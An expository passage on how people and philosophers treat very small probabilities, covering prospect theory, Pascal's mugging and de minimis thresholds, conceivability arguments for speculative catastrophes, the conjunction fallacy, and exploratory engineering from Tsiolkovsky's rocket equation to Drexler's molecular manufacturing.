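Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice, seems at first to predict the opposite of neglect. Its authors, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, proposed that people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which differs from its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave this formula for the weight of a loss with probability p:

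w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. A smaller δ raises the weight of small probabilities and lowers the weight of large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ from the choices of 25 graduate students, and the median for losses was 0.69. For a probability of 0.01, the formula gives:

w(0.01) = 0.0417 / (0.0417 + 0.9931)^1.449 ≈ 0.040

A 1 per cent chance of a loss therefore gets about four times the weight it would have in a calculation of expected loss. For the $4 loss in the insurance experiment, this implies a bid of about 16 cents, or about 10 cents after allowing for the theory's other assumption, that the pain of a loss grows slightly more slowly than its size. The students' own answers varied in how far they exceeded the expected loss. Their median response treated a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 (an expected loss of $2) as equivalent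 to a certain loss of $3, and a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 (an expected loss of $4) as equivalent to a certain loss of $14.

Tversky and Kahneman say the formula fits well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so even the value for 0.01 is outside that range. For a probability of 1 in a million, the formula gives a weight of about 1 in 14,000, or 72 times the probability, but their data don't support using it there. They warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

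The original version of the theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published as *Prospect Theory* in 1979, explains how both could happen. In their account, people first simplify a decision, for example by rounding numbers and discarding extremely unlikely outcomes, and then weigh whatever is left. Kahneman and Tversky called the first stage editing. People who round a 1 per cent risk down to zero at this stage will bid nothing for insurance, while those who keep it will overweight it and bid too much. This would produce the two peaks that McClelland, Schulze and Coursey found, though the theory does not predict who will discard a risk or how small it must be. *Flood insurance demand and probability weighting*, which also used data from 1,041 Dutch homeowners, offers some support, finding that those who used a threshold of concern tended to give less weight to low flood probabilities.

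### Learning about rare events from experience

In most experiments of this kind, people read the probabilities. Outside the laboratory they often have to learn them from experience, which can reverse their choices. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 students in Israel each answer three of six problems. Half read a description of the options. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see what each paid before making a choice that counted.

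One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the description, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience made people underweight the rare outcome.

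A large part of the explanation is that the students pressed the buttons only a few times, with a median of 15 presses for each problem, or about seven for each button. An outcome with a 10 per cent chance fails to appear in seven tries almost half the time, and 78 per cent of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability suggests. Hertwig and colleagues compare parents and doctors considering a vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. A parent reads the figure, while a doctor who knows the same figure has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen the vaccine cause a seizure.

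Psychologists disagree about whether sampling error fully explains the difference. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's view that it does. On that view, people who have never seen an event do not underweight its probability, because they have had no chance to learn that probability. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error is only part of the explanation. In other experiments, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain loss at first, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they preferred the gamble.

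If a catastrophe has never happened, everyone has experienced only uneventful years. A hundred such years are weak evidence against a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, since at that probability there is about a 90 per cent chance of a quiet century. Those quiet years may still make people who run a dangerous facility feel safer than outsiders who have only read about it, even when both groups have seen the same estimate.

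### Pascal's mugging and the case for a threshold

None of this settles whether people are wrong to ignore small probabilities. Some philosophers think rational people may ignore them, or even that they should. The probability below which a risk is left out of a decision is called a *de minimis* threshold, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

In 1777 the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed that anyone may treat a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. He had worked out from mortality tables that a man of 56 had about that chance of dying within the next 24 hours, and healthy men of that age don't worry about dying that day. He applied the rule to the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on.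 Each possible length of game adds 1 ducat to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, but nobody would pay a fortune to play. Under Buffon's threshold the player ignores any game that lasts more than 13 tosses, so the game is worth 13 ducats.

Buffon's argument shows that people stay calm about a small chance of death, but they may not be treating that chance as zero. A man of 56 can do little today about the chance that he will die before tomorrow, so he has no reason to dwell on it, however much it matters. He may still take the risk seriously enough to buy life insurance.

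The modern case for a threshold comes largely from a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal an extra 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man will keep his word. The expected gain is:

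1/10 quadrillion × 1,000 quadrillion days = 100 days

The offer's expected value of a hundred happy days is worth more than the wallet, so someone who goes by expected value should hand the wallet over. If Pascal thinks the mugger is less likely to deliver, the mugger can promise more. The same calculation works for threats, and one could apply it to almost any imagined catastrophe by supposing enough victims.

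In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He thinks that people who always maximise expected value will needlessly ruin themselves by accepting offers like the mugger's. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Nicholas Smith makes a weaker claim in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), that rational people are permitted to ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. He reasons that decision-making is a practical activity, and that no practical activity demands infinite precision. A carpenter, for example, has not made a mistake if he cuts a shelf a hair's breadth too short.

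Pascal could also refuse the mugger without using a threshold. He could hold that there is a limit to how good any outcome can be, or he could become more sceptical as the promise grows, so that a promise a thousand times larger is at least a thousand times less likely to be true. Even if a threshold is the right answer, the mugger's offer is only a reason for an extremely low one. Monton's threshold would exclude hardly any catastrophe that scientists have tried to assess. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude many of them, but his reason for choosing it had nothing to do with offers like the mugger's. The mugging argument concerns probabilities billions of times smaller than 1 in 100,000, so calling a risk of that size a Pascal's mugging is not a good reason to dismiss it.

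Any threshold also creates a sudden jump in how much weight a risk gets. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 9,999 chance of a billion deaths has an expected loss of about 100,000 deaths, while a 1 in 10,001 chance is treated as zero. For a speculative catastrophe, the decision would depend on a difference in probability too small for anyone to estimate.

### How to divide a risk until it disappears

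A more serious difficulty is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely someone describes it. Suppose a regulator ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an engineered pathogen will escape from a laboratory and kill a million people, so the regulator has to consider it. An analyst then divides the accident into twenty variants, according to which of twenty laboratories the pathogen escapes from. Only one variant can happen, and each has a probability of 1 in 20,000. All twenty are below the threshold, so the regulator ignores them all. But the chance that a million people will die has not changed:

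20 × 1/20,000 = 1/1,000

The expected loss is still 1,000 deaths, and the rule now counts it as zero.

The analyst may not have meant to hide anything, since a thorough report naturally distinguishes one laboratory from another. If an outcome is described in enough detail, such as the hour of the accident and the names of the victims, its probability will fall below any threshold. Someone who applied the rule to complete descriptions would ignore every possible future, including those in which nothing goes wrong.

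Dividing a risk can, however, make people worry more about a vivid part than about the whole. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found that the description of a risk can lead people to make hypothetical insurance choices that violate basic laws of probability. In their best-known example, people offered more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than others offered for insurance that covered death from any cause. A regulator with a fixed threshold would be more likely to ignore the part than the whole.

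The obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of outcomes that are about equally bad, then compare the total with the threshold. This works for the twenty laboratories because the number of deaths doesn't depend on which one the pathogen escapes from. When the losses differ, someone has to decide which outcomes to group together, and that choice can determine whether the total falls below the threshold. A category such as "any disaster that kills more than a million people" includes wars, asteroid impacts and natural epidemics, so its probability will exceed almost any threshold. But if the category is one strain of one pathogen, its probability may be below the threshold even when the danger from all pathogens is large.

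Another repair needs no categories. The decision-maker ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the worst ones only as long as their combined probability stays below the threshold, then does the same with the best. The philosopher Petra Kosonen calls this tail discounting. Suppose the twenty variants would kill different numbers of people, from 1 million to 1.19 million. The regulator can ignore the worst variant, which has a probability of 1 in 20,000, but not the second worst as well, because their combined probability of 1 in 10,000 is not below the threshold. The other nineteen variants therefore stay in the calculation. Dividing an outcome more finely makes almost no difference, because it does not change the probability of a result at least that bad.

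Tail discounting therefore solves the division problem, but it does so by ignoring the worst outcomes first. If human extinction is the worst outcome on the list and its probability is below the threshold, the rule removes it and keeps the smaller disasters. This is a strange way to deal with catastrophic risk unless there is a separate reason to think such a small chance of extinction does not matter.

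Smith can avoid the problem more simply, because he claims only that for each decision there is some probability small enough to ignore, not that one threshold suits every decision. For the twenty variants, that probability would have to be less than 1 in 20,000. But a regulator who needs to know whether a particular risk is small enough to ignore cannot use his principle to find out.

### Repeated risks

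Small probabilities also add up over time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each reactor component might have a one in a million chance of failing catastrophically on any given day. With many reactors, each containing many such components, the engineers would soon have run that risk a million times. A catastrophe would then be likely, even though no single chance they ignored was above their threshold.

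Risks also add up across people. The US Food and Drug Administration has long treated an extra lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million as negligible when it judges residues of animal drugs in food. If 300 million people face that risk, about 300 of them will get cancer as a result. The agency may reasonably accept this, but a negligible risk to each person does not mean that the total harm is negligible.

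A defender of thresholds can reply that people should apply them to whole policies. The engineers would then estimate the probability that at least one component in any reactor will fail while the reactors are in use, which would be large. The period to consider is reasonably clear for reactors, but less clear for a danger with no natural end. Chapman and Morrison's estimate for asteroids, 1 in 10,000 per century, amounts to about 1 in a million per year and about 1 in 1,000 per millennium. Under Buffon's threshold, a government that planned one year at a time would always ignore asteroids, while one that planned for a thousand years would not.

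The period over which a risk is stated affects how ordinary people respond to it, too. Robinson and Botzen describe a study in which people rated a flood risk as higher when told of a 33 per cent chance of a flood within 40 years than when told of a 1 per cent chance each year, although the two figures are equivalent. In another study, people were more willing to wear seat belts after seeing the chance of an accident over 40,000 car journeys, about a lifetime's worth, than after seeing the chance for a single journey. Chaudhry and colleagues consider it an open question whether such effects last.

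## What imagining a scenario can and cannot show

Pascal's mugger can be used to test a decision rule even if nobody believes in him. Speculative catastrophes are also imaginary, in the sense that nobody has seen one, but people who describe them usually mean to make a claim about the real world. Some listeners find such a scenario easy to picture and conclude that it could happen, while others refuse to think about it because somebody made it up.

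### From Hume to Chalmers

Philosophers have long argued from what people can conceive to what is possible. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), called it an established maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". He wrote that we can form the idea of a golden mountain, so one could exist, but that we regard a mountain without a valley as impossible because we cannot form the idea of it.

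One difficulty is that people who know too little seem able to conceive of impossible things. Someone who does not know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus can easily imagine one existing without the other. Later philosophers have therefore tried to define conceiving more precisely. Stephen Yablo proposed in 1993 that a person can conceive of something if they can imagine a world that they take to make it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007), he treats this as evidence that the thing is possible, though further facts can overturn that evidence. Eyesight is likewise good evidence of what is in front of us, although it sometimes misleads.

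David Chalmers made a stronger claim in 2002, that the right kind of conceiving guarantees possibility. On his account, one has to form a coherent picture of a situation in which the statement in question is true, not just notice no contradiction in it. The picture has to survive any amount of further reasoning, and one has to treat the situation as a way the actual world might turn out to be. For example, the liquid in rivers and lakes might have turned out not to be H2O, and Chalmers counts that as a real possibility. But he agrees with most philosophers that, given that water is H2O, there could not have been water without hydrogen.

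These conditions make the claim easier to defend but harder to use, because nobody can check that an imagined scenario would hold up under all possible reasoning. For example, it is easy to imagine a mathematician announcing a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, without imagining the number itself. The mathematician in that scenario could be mistaken.

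Even a successful argument of this kind shows very little about technology. Philosophers in this debate usually ask about *metaphysical possibility*, which means whether the world could have been a certain way, perhaps with different laws of nature. This is slightly stricter than logical possibility. The sentence "a prime number is prime minister" breaks no rule of formal logic, but no number could be prime minister. Metaphysical possibility is still much looser than physical possibility. Since the Middle Ages, inventors have drawn wheels with hinged weights that swing outwards on one side, so that this side always seems heavier and the wheel ought to turn for ever. Such a wheel might do so in a world with other laws, but in ours it stops, because the side where the weights hang further out has fewer of them. An argument from conceivability could at best establish that the wheel is metaphysically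 possible, and would leave open whether the laws of nature allow it and whether anyone could build it.

### Transparent iron

In his 1998 paper *Modal Epistemology*, Peter van Inwagen argued that people who claim to imagine a remote possibility have usually imagined something else. Someone who wants to show that a thick sheet of solid iron could be transparent might picture a scientist at a Nobel Prize ceremony thanking supporters of the search for transparent iron and holding up a clear slab. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains that this picture would fit a hoax or a comic sketch just as well, because nothing in it makes the slab iron. In a passage quoted by Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, van Inwagen says that imagining transparent iron would take as much structural detail as physicists use when they try to explain superconductivity.

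It is also easy to picture a solid bar of iron floating in water, an example that Fischer and Leon discuss in *The Modal-Knowno Problem*. To float, the bar would have to be less dense than water, so it would need either different atoms or more space between them. Iron is nearly eight times as dense as water, so its atoms would have to be about twice as far apart in every direction. Anyone who says that iron could float has to explain what would hold such a solid together, and picturing the bar does not help with that.

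Van Inwagen accepts some claims about what is possible. He grants that we know a table could have stood two feet to the left, and that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. He also thinks we can reasonably believe, from what we know about matter, that no moon could be made of cheese. His doubts concern possibilities far from ordinary life. He observes that people have always judged the distance of nearby objects fairly well, but that before astronomy they were just as confident in badly wrong judgements about the distance of the sun and the stars.

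He thinks many philosophers also misuse logic. A scenario that contains a contradiction is impossible, but a scenario without one may still be impossible. Similarly, if a map marks some uninhabitable islands but not necessarily all of them, an unmarked island may still be uninhabitable.

Arguments from imagination also tend to end in stalemate. One philosopher says that she could exist even if nothing material did, and that anything immaterial is necessarily immaterial. She concludes that she is not a material thing. Her opponent says that he could exist even if nothing immaterial did, and that anything material is necessarily material. He concludes that he is a material thing. Each finds their own first premise easy to imagine. People who disagree about a speculative catastrophe can get stuck in the same way if one imagines a pathogen escaping from a laboratory and the other imagines the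 safety measures working.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri think van Inwagen goes too far. He assumes, following Yablo, that we can discover an unrealised possibility only by imagining a whole world that contains it. They prefer an account by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which we suppose that something is true, work out what would follow, and see whether we reach a contradiction. The search has to be thorough, and it becomes harder as the supposition moves further from the actual world, because we can rely on fewer of the facts we know. But something hard to know may still be knowable. They mention a universe containing only two metal spheres that orbit each other. It is nothing like everyday life, yet we can say quite a lot about how the spheres would move, because we can assume the actual laws of nature and we know how metal spheres behave.

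Most speculative technologies resemble the two spheres in this respect, since the people who propose them assume the existing laws of nature. Someone who imagines a machine that copies itself can ask where it gets its energy, what it is made of and how it gets rid of heat, and can calculate some of the answers. Detailed engineering designs take this method much further. The result can be good evidence, but most of its value comes from the physics. Only picturing grey dust spreading across a field shows no more than picturing the Nobel ceremony did.

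### What thought experiments are for

A thought experiment can be useful even when it gives no evidence about what is feasible. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo used one against the Aristotelian principle that heavier bodies fall faster. Suppose someone ties a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. The principle implies two incompatible results, so Galileo could tell without an experiment that something was wrong with it.

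Galileo's stones are ordinary objects, but an impossible supposition can test a principle too. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon asks whether anyone with such a ring would have a reason to be just. A reader who thinks the shepherd acted wrongly, even though nobody could catch him, has to give up the principle that crimes are wrong only because criminals risk punishment. The story can test this principle even though no such ring exists, because the principle was supposed to explain what makes a crime wrong, and the story describes a crime with no risk of punishment.

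An imagined counterexample works only against principles meant to cover the imagined case. "Keep your promises" may be an excellent rule for ordinary life even if we can imagine a situation in which keeping a promise would destroy a city.

A forecast needs more detail than a thought experiment. Someone who predicted a crime wave caused by magic rings would have to estimate the probability that such rings will exist, and if that is zero, so is the probability of the crime wave. The forecaster would also need details that Plato could leave out. Eyes work by absorbing light, so a completely invisible man would be blind and would find it hard to seize a throne, as the shepherd does in Plato's story. We could suppose that the ring lets him see anyway, but that changes another fact about optics, and it is unclear which facts we can still use. Two people who start from the same impossible supposition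 can therefore reach different predictions without either making a mistake.

### White bears and other refusals

Some people will not reason from a supposition. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what colour the bears are there. A 37-year-old man replied that he had seen a black bear and no other kind. When Luria pressed him, he said he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear, but he had not seen one himself and so could not say. A younger man who was listening said that, going by Luria's words, the bears must be white. Villagers with even a little schooling usually gave that answer.

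Luria concluded that people without schooling reasoned from their own experience rather than from abstract premises. But the man of 37 may have reasoned well and declined to accept the terms of the exercise. His remark about the old man is itself a supposition, and outside a test it is sensible to trust witnesses over a stranger's generalisations. Later work supports this reading. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported in 2005 that Brazilian adults with little schooling reasoned better from unfamiliar premises when the experimenters presented them as facts about another planet. Apparently these adults could reason from a supposition once it was clear that nobody was asking them to believe it.

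Educated people often avoid a supposition by disputing its details. Scott Alexander discussed this habit in *The Least Convenient Possible World* (2009). In one moral puzzle, a surgeon could save several dying patients by killing a healthy traveller and transplanting his organs. A listener may object that the patients' bodies would probably reject the organs. This avoids the question of whether it would be right to kill the traveller if the operation worked. Alexander recommends imagining the world in which one's objection fails, in this case one where the traveller is a perfect match. A listener who still objects learns that organ rejection was not their real reason.

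The same test helps with speculative risks. Someone may say that an engineered pandemic is not worth preparing for because no laboratory could make the pathogen. They can ask themselves what they would think if a laboratory did make it. If they would still oppose the preparations, perhaps because they expect them to fail, their opposition does not depend on the argument about laboratories.

Experiments suggest that people struggle to accept the outcomes a scenario states. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Arseny Ryazanov and colleagues, 2018) describes seven studies in which 968 participants read moral dilemmas that stated exactly what each action would lead to. Participants replaced the stated outcomes with their own estimates of what would probably happen, and those estimates influenced their moral judgements. In *When Skeptical, Stick With the Norm* (2019),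 Anita Körner, Susanne Joffe and Roland Deutsch varied how plausible such dilemmas were and found that people were more likely to keep to the ordinary moral rule when a dilemma was less plausible, for example by refusing to sacrifice one person to save several.

Someone who seems untroubled by a described catastrophe may therefore have assumed it was unlikely, even if the question was only how bad it would be. To find out how bad people think the outcome is, an interviewer should ask them separately how likely they think it is.

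There can also be good reasons for refusing to suppose something, for example that the questioner may apply the answer to a different case. Defenders of torture often describe a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb that will soon go off. In the story, it is certain that the bomb exists, that the police have the right man, and that he will tell the truth under torture in time. Someone who agrees that torture would be justified in that situation has given up the principle that it is always wrong, but has not agreed that the police should be allowed to torture suspects, because real police officers hardly ever know any of those things. If the questioner is likely to ignore the difference, it is reasonable to decline the question or to insist on stating the difference first.

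Refusing to answer is also reasonable when the answer depends on details the supposition leaves open. An official asked how to respond to a self-copying machine can fairly ask how quickly it copies itself and what it needs to do so. If nobody can say, there may be no useful answer yet.

### How imagining an event changes its apparent probability

People who agree to imagine an event may then judge its likelihood differently. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, although the students had learned nothing new about the election. Carroll explained the result by the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely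 or common something is by how easily it comes to mind.

If being easy to imagine makes an event seem more likely, trying to imagine one that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) tested this by telling students about an illness supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused symptoms that are easy to imagine (headaches, muscle aches and low energy), and others that it caused symptoms that are hard to imagine (disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver). Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about them. Those who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were *less* likely to catch it.

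Asking sceptical people to picture a catastrophe could therefore backfire. If they struggle, they may become more confident that it will not happen. This is only a guess, because the students in the experiment were judging an illness that sounded fairly ordinary, not the end of civilisation.

Imagining an event does not always change what people believe. In Lane, Ronfard and colleagues (2016), *Children's imagination and belief*, 39 children aged four to eight tried to imagine strange events, such as someone making blue applesauce, before saying whether they could happen. Their answers were much the same as those of another 39 children who skipped the exercise. But within the exercise group, children who said they had managed to imagine an event were more likely to think it possible, particularly if they described an ordinary way for it to happen. Perhaps they could imagine it because they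 already knew how it might happen, which would fit the idea that children judge possibility by searching for circumstances in which an event could occur. The children judged whether events could happen, not how likely they were, so the study does not contradict the experiments on adults.

### Why detailed scenarios seem more likely

A detail can make an event easier to imagine, but it can never make the event more probable. If A and B are any two events, then:

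P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

"A and B" cannot be more probable than A, because A is true whenever both are. People who judge the combination more likely than one of its parts commit the *conjunction fallacy*, which Tversky and Kahneman made famous with a description of an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Yudkowsky reports in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that 89 per cent of 88 undergraduates ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

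Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. A bet with real money avoids that problem. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered 125 students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared during 20 rolls. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, and 65 per cent of the students chose it, presumably because it looked more like the results of a mostly green die. But the longer sequence cannot appear unless the shorter one does. A green face comes up two times in three, so the longer sequence is two-thirds as likely at any given point in the rolls.

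Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, and reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The second group's estimate was more than three times the first's, although the combined event had to be less likely than the suspension alone.

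No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. We also can't tell which group was further from the truth. The invasion may have made a suspension seem too likely by supplying a convincing cause. Or the analysts who heard only about the suspension may have given too low a figure because they couldn't think of anything that would lead to one. The second explanation is more worrying for anyone who asks experts a broad question, such as how likely a technology is to cause a catastrophe. The experts may give a low figure because no particular story comes to mind.

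Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with a disaster. One group gave an average probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America within a year that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group gave 3.1 per cent to an earthquake in California causing such a flood. Yudkowsky describes a similar case from Johnson and colleagues' work on flight insurance. Business students about to fly to Thailand would pay $17.19 on average for terrorism cover on the flight home alone, but others would pay only $7.44 for cover on the whole trip.

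The mistake becomes less common when people count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When others estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the mistake. Counting probably helps because people can easily see that the older men with heart attacks are among the men with heart attacks. This method is harder to apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once, but a forecaster can still imagine 1,000 possible futures and ask how many contain each event.

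Imagining a scenario is most misleading when the scenario has many steps, because people tend to overestimate the probability that all of them will happen. If seven independent steps each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. People also tend to underestimate the probability of a danger that could arise in several ways. If seven independent routes to a disaster each have a 10 per cent chance of leading to it, the probability that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent.

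A detailed story can make people too calm as well as too frightened. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says that nobody needs to worry about a war fought with nanotechnology, because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first and stop it spreading until there is a defence against every possible attack. The reassurance fails if any part of that story turns out to be wrong.

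Detail thus makes a scenario more convincing while making it less probable. This is compatible with van Inwagen's demand for more detail, because he was asking about possibility. A complete account of how one virus could escape from one laboratory shows that some kind of escape is possible if every step is physically possible and the steps fit together. The account will still almost certainly be wrong about what actually happens. Estimating how likely an escape is requires considering that route together with all the others, including those nobody has described.

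## How to show that an unbuilt technology is feasible

Engineers can sometimes show that a machine would work long before anyone can build it. The American engineer Eric Drexler calls this *exploratory engineering*, which means analysing designs for such machines to find out what known physical law allows. He used it to defend his proposal for factories that would assemble products from individual molecules, and he often cites early work on space rockets as a precedent.

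### Designing a machine that nobody can make

The designer first chooses a function, such as putting a payload into orbit, and then looks for a mechanism that would perform it according to thoroughly tested physics. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994) rules out wormholes, because the physics behind them is too new, and breakthroughs in long-range weather forecasting, because they would require discoveries that nobody can know in advance.

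The designer then allows wide safety margins. Suppose a machine needs a cable that can hold 1 tonne, and the best calculation puts the cable's strength somewhere between 3 and 10 tonnes. A scientist would consider this estimate imprecise, but the cable is strong enough anywhere in the range. A designer who cannot find a margin like this changes the design until there is one.

If a design still works under pessimistic assumptions, it sets a lower bound on what is possible. Later engineers will probably do better, because they will know more. One sound design is enough to set this bound, however many others fail, whereas setting an upper bound requires an argument that covers every possible design, including those nobody has thought of.

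Scientists normally want to know which theory is true, and a single failed prediction can count heavily against a theory. Engineers need only one design that works, so they can avoid materials and effects they do not understand. Ordinary engineers also have to build their design with existing tools, at a price somebody will pay. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* explains that an exploratory design leads to knowledge of what future manufacturing could produce, not to a product. The exploratory designer can therefore ignore today's tools and choose parts that are easy to analyse, even if better ones exist.

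The drawback of this freedom is that there is no prototype to test. Safety margins protect a design against errors in quantities the designer has thought about, but not against effects the designer has missed. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds than the one that destroyed it in November 1940, but they had not realised that a moderate wind could set the deck twisting until it broke. Szabo thinks computer simulation can show with reasonable confidence that an unbuilt machine would work, but a simulation includes only the effects its programmers knew about.

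### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wrote *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* in 1898 and published it in 1903, when nobody had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket of any size. A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backwards. If it throws out a small fraction of its mass, its speed rises by that fraction of the exhaust speed. Adding up all these small gains as the rocket gets lighter gives the rocket equation:

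change in velocity = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the empty mass includes everything except the propellant. An object in a low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s. Gravity and air resistance cost a rocket roughly another 1.6 km/s on the way up, so it needs a total velocity change of about 9.4 km/s. Modern engines that burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. Rearranging the equation gives:

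full mass / empty mass = e^(9.4/4.4) = e^2.14 ≈ 8.5

So the full rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one. Propellant makes up 88 per cent of the weight at take-off, which leaves 12 per cent for the tanks, the engines and the payload. That is difficult but not absurd. If the exhaust speed were only 1 km/s, roughly what gunpowder gives, the ratio would have to be about 12,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that gunpowder would not work and that liquid fuels might.

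Tsiolkovsky's figures had no safety margin. He used an ideal exhaust speed of 5.7 km/s, about 30 per cent more than such engines achieve, which would make the full rocket only 5.2 times as heavy as the empty one. But his conclusion still holds, because a rocket can drop its empty tanks on the way up. Suppose the tanks and engines weigh 15 per cent as much as the propellant they carry. A single rocket could not then reach orbit even without a payload, because its propellant, tanks and engines would add up to 101 per cent of its take-off weight. Two stacked rockets, each supplying half the velocity change, could put about 6 per cent of the take-off weight into orbit. Tsiolkovsky published a scheme for such "rocket trains" in 1929.

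Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes Drexler as saying that early 20th-century engineers could not make large aerospace vehicles, but understood rocket physics and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. That was enough to show that spaceflight was physically possible and that known materials would probably be adequate. A review of Drexler's work, published on the programmer John Walker's website Fourmilab, points out that Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks, guidance system or launch site.

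Tsiolkovsky also could not use the equation to work out when people would solve these problems, what it would cost or whether anyone would try. Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. The first rocket to reach space, in 1944, was a German weapon, and the one that launched the first satellite in 1957 burned kerosene, not hydrogen. Tsiolkovsky's paper had little influence on this work outside Russia, where few people could read it until much later.

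Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes another successful case. In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and television to almost the whole world. Such satellites first worked about 19 years later. Clarke expected people to live aboard them, which turned out to be unnecessary. His design was a sound lower bound on what satellites could do, but it poorly described the ones engineers built.

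Epoch AI, a research organisation, admits that it chose its examples to make a point and that the record might look much worse if anyone could list the failures. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list. These successes show that the method can work, but not how often a careful exploratory design turns out to be wrong.

### Drexler and Smalley on molecular manufacturing

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed tiny machines called assemblers that would build objects by placing molecules precisely. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he claimed that assemblers could bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern". Exploratory engineering can't establish a claim this broad, because one sound design proves that only one kind of product is possible.

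Drexler made his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book based on his doctoral thesis. There he made a narrower claim about stiff machines built mostly from diamond-like materials. He calculated that one device could carry out more than a million assembly operations a second, and that a factory of such devices could build a 1 kg object in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours.

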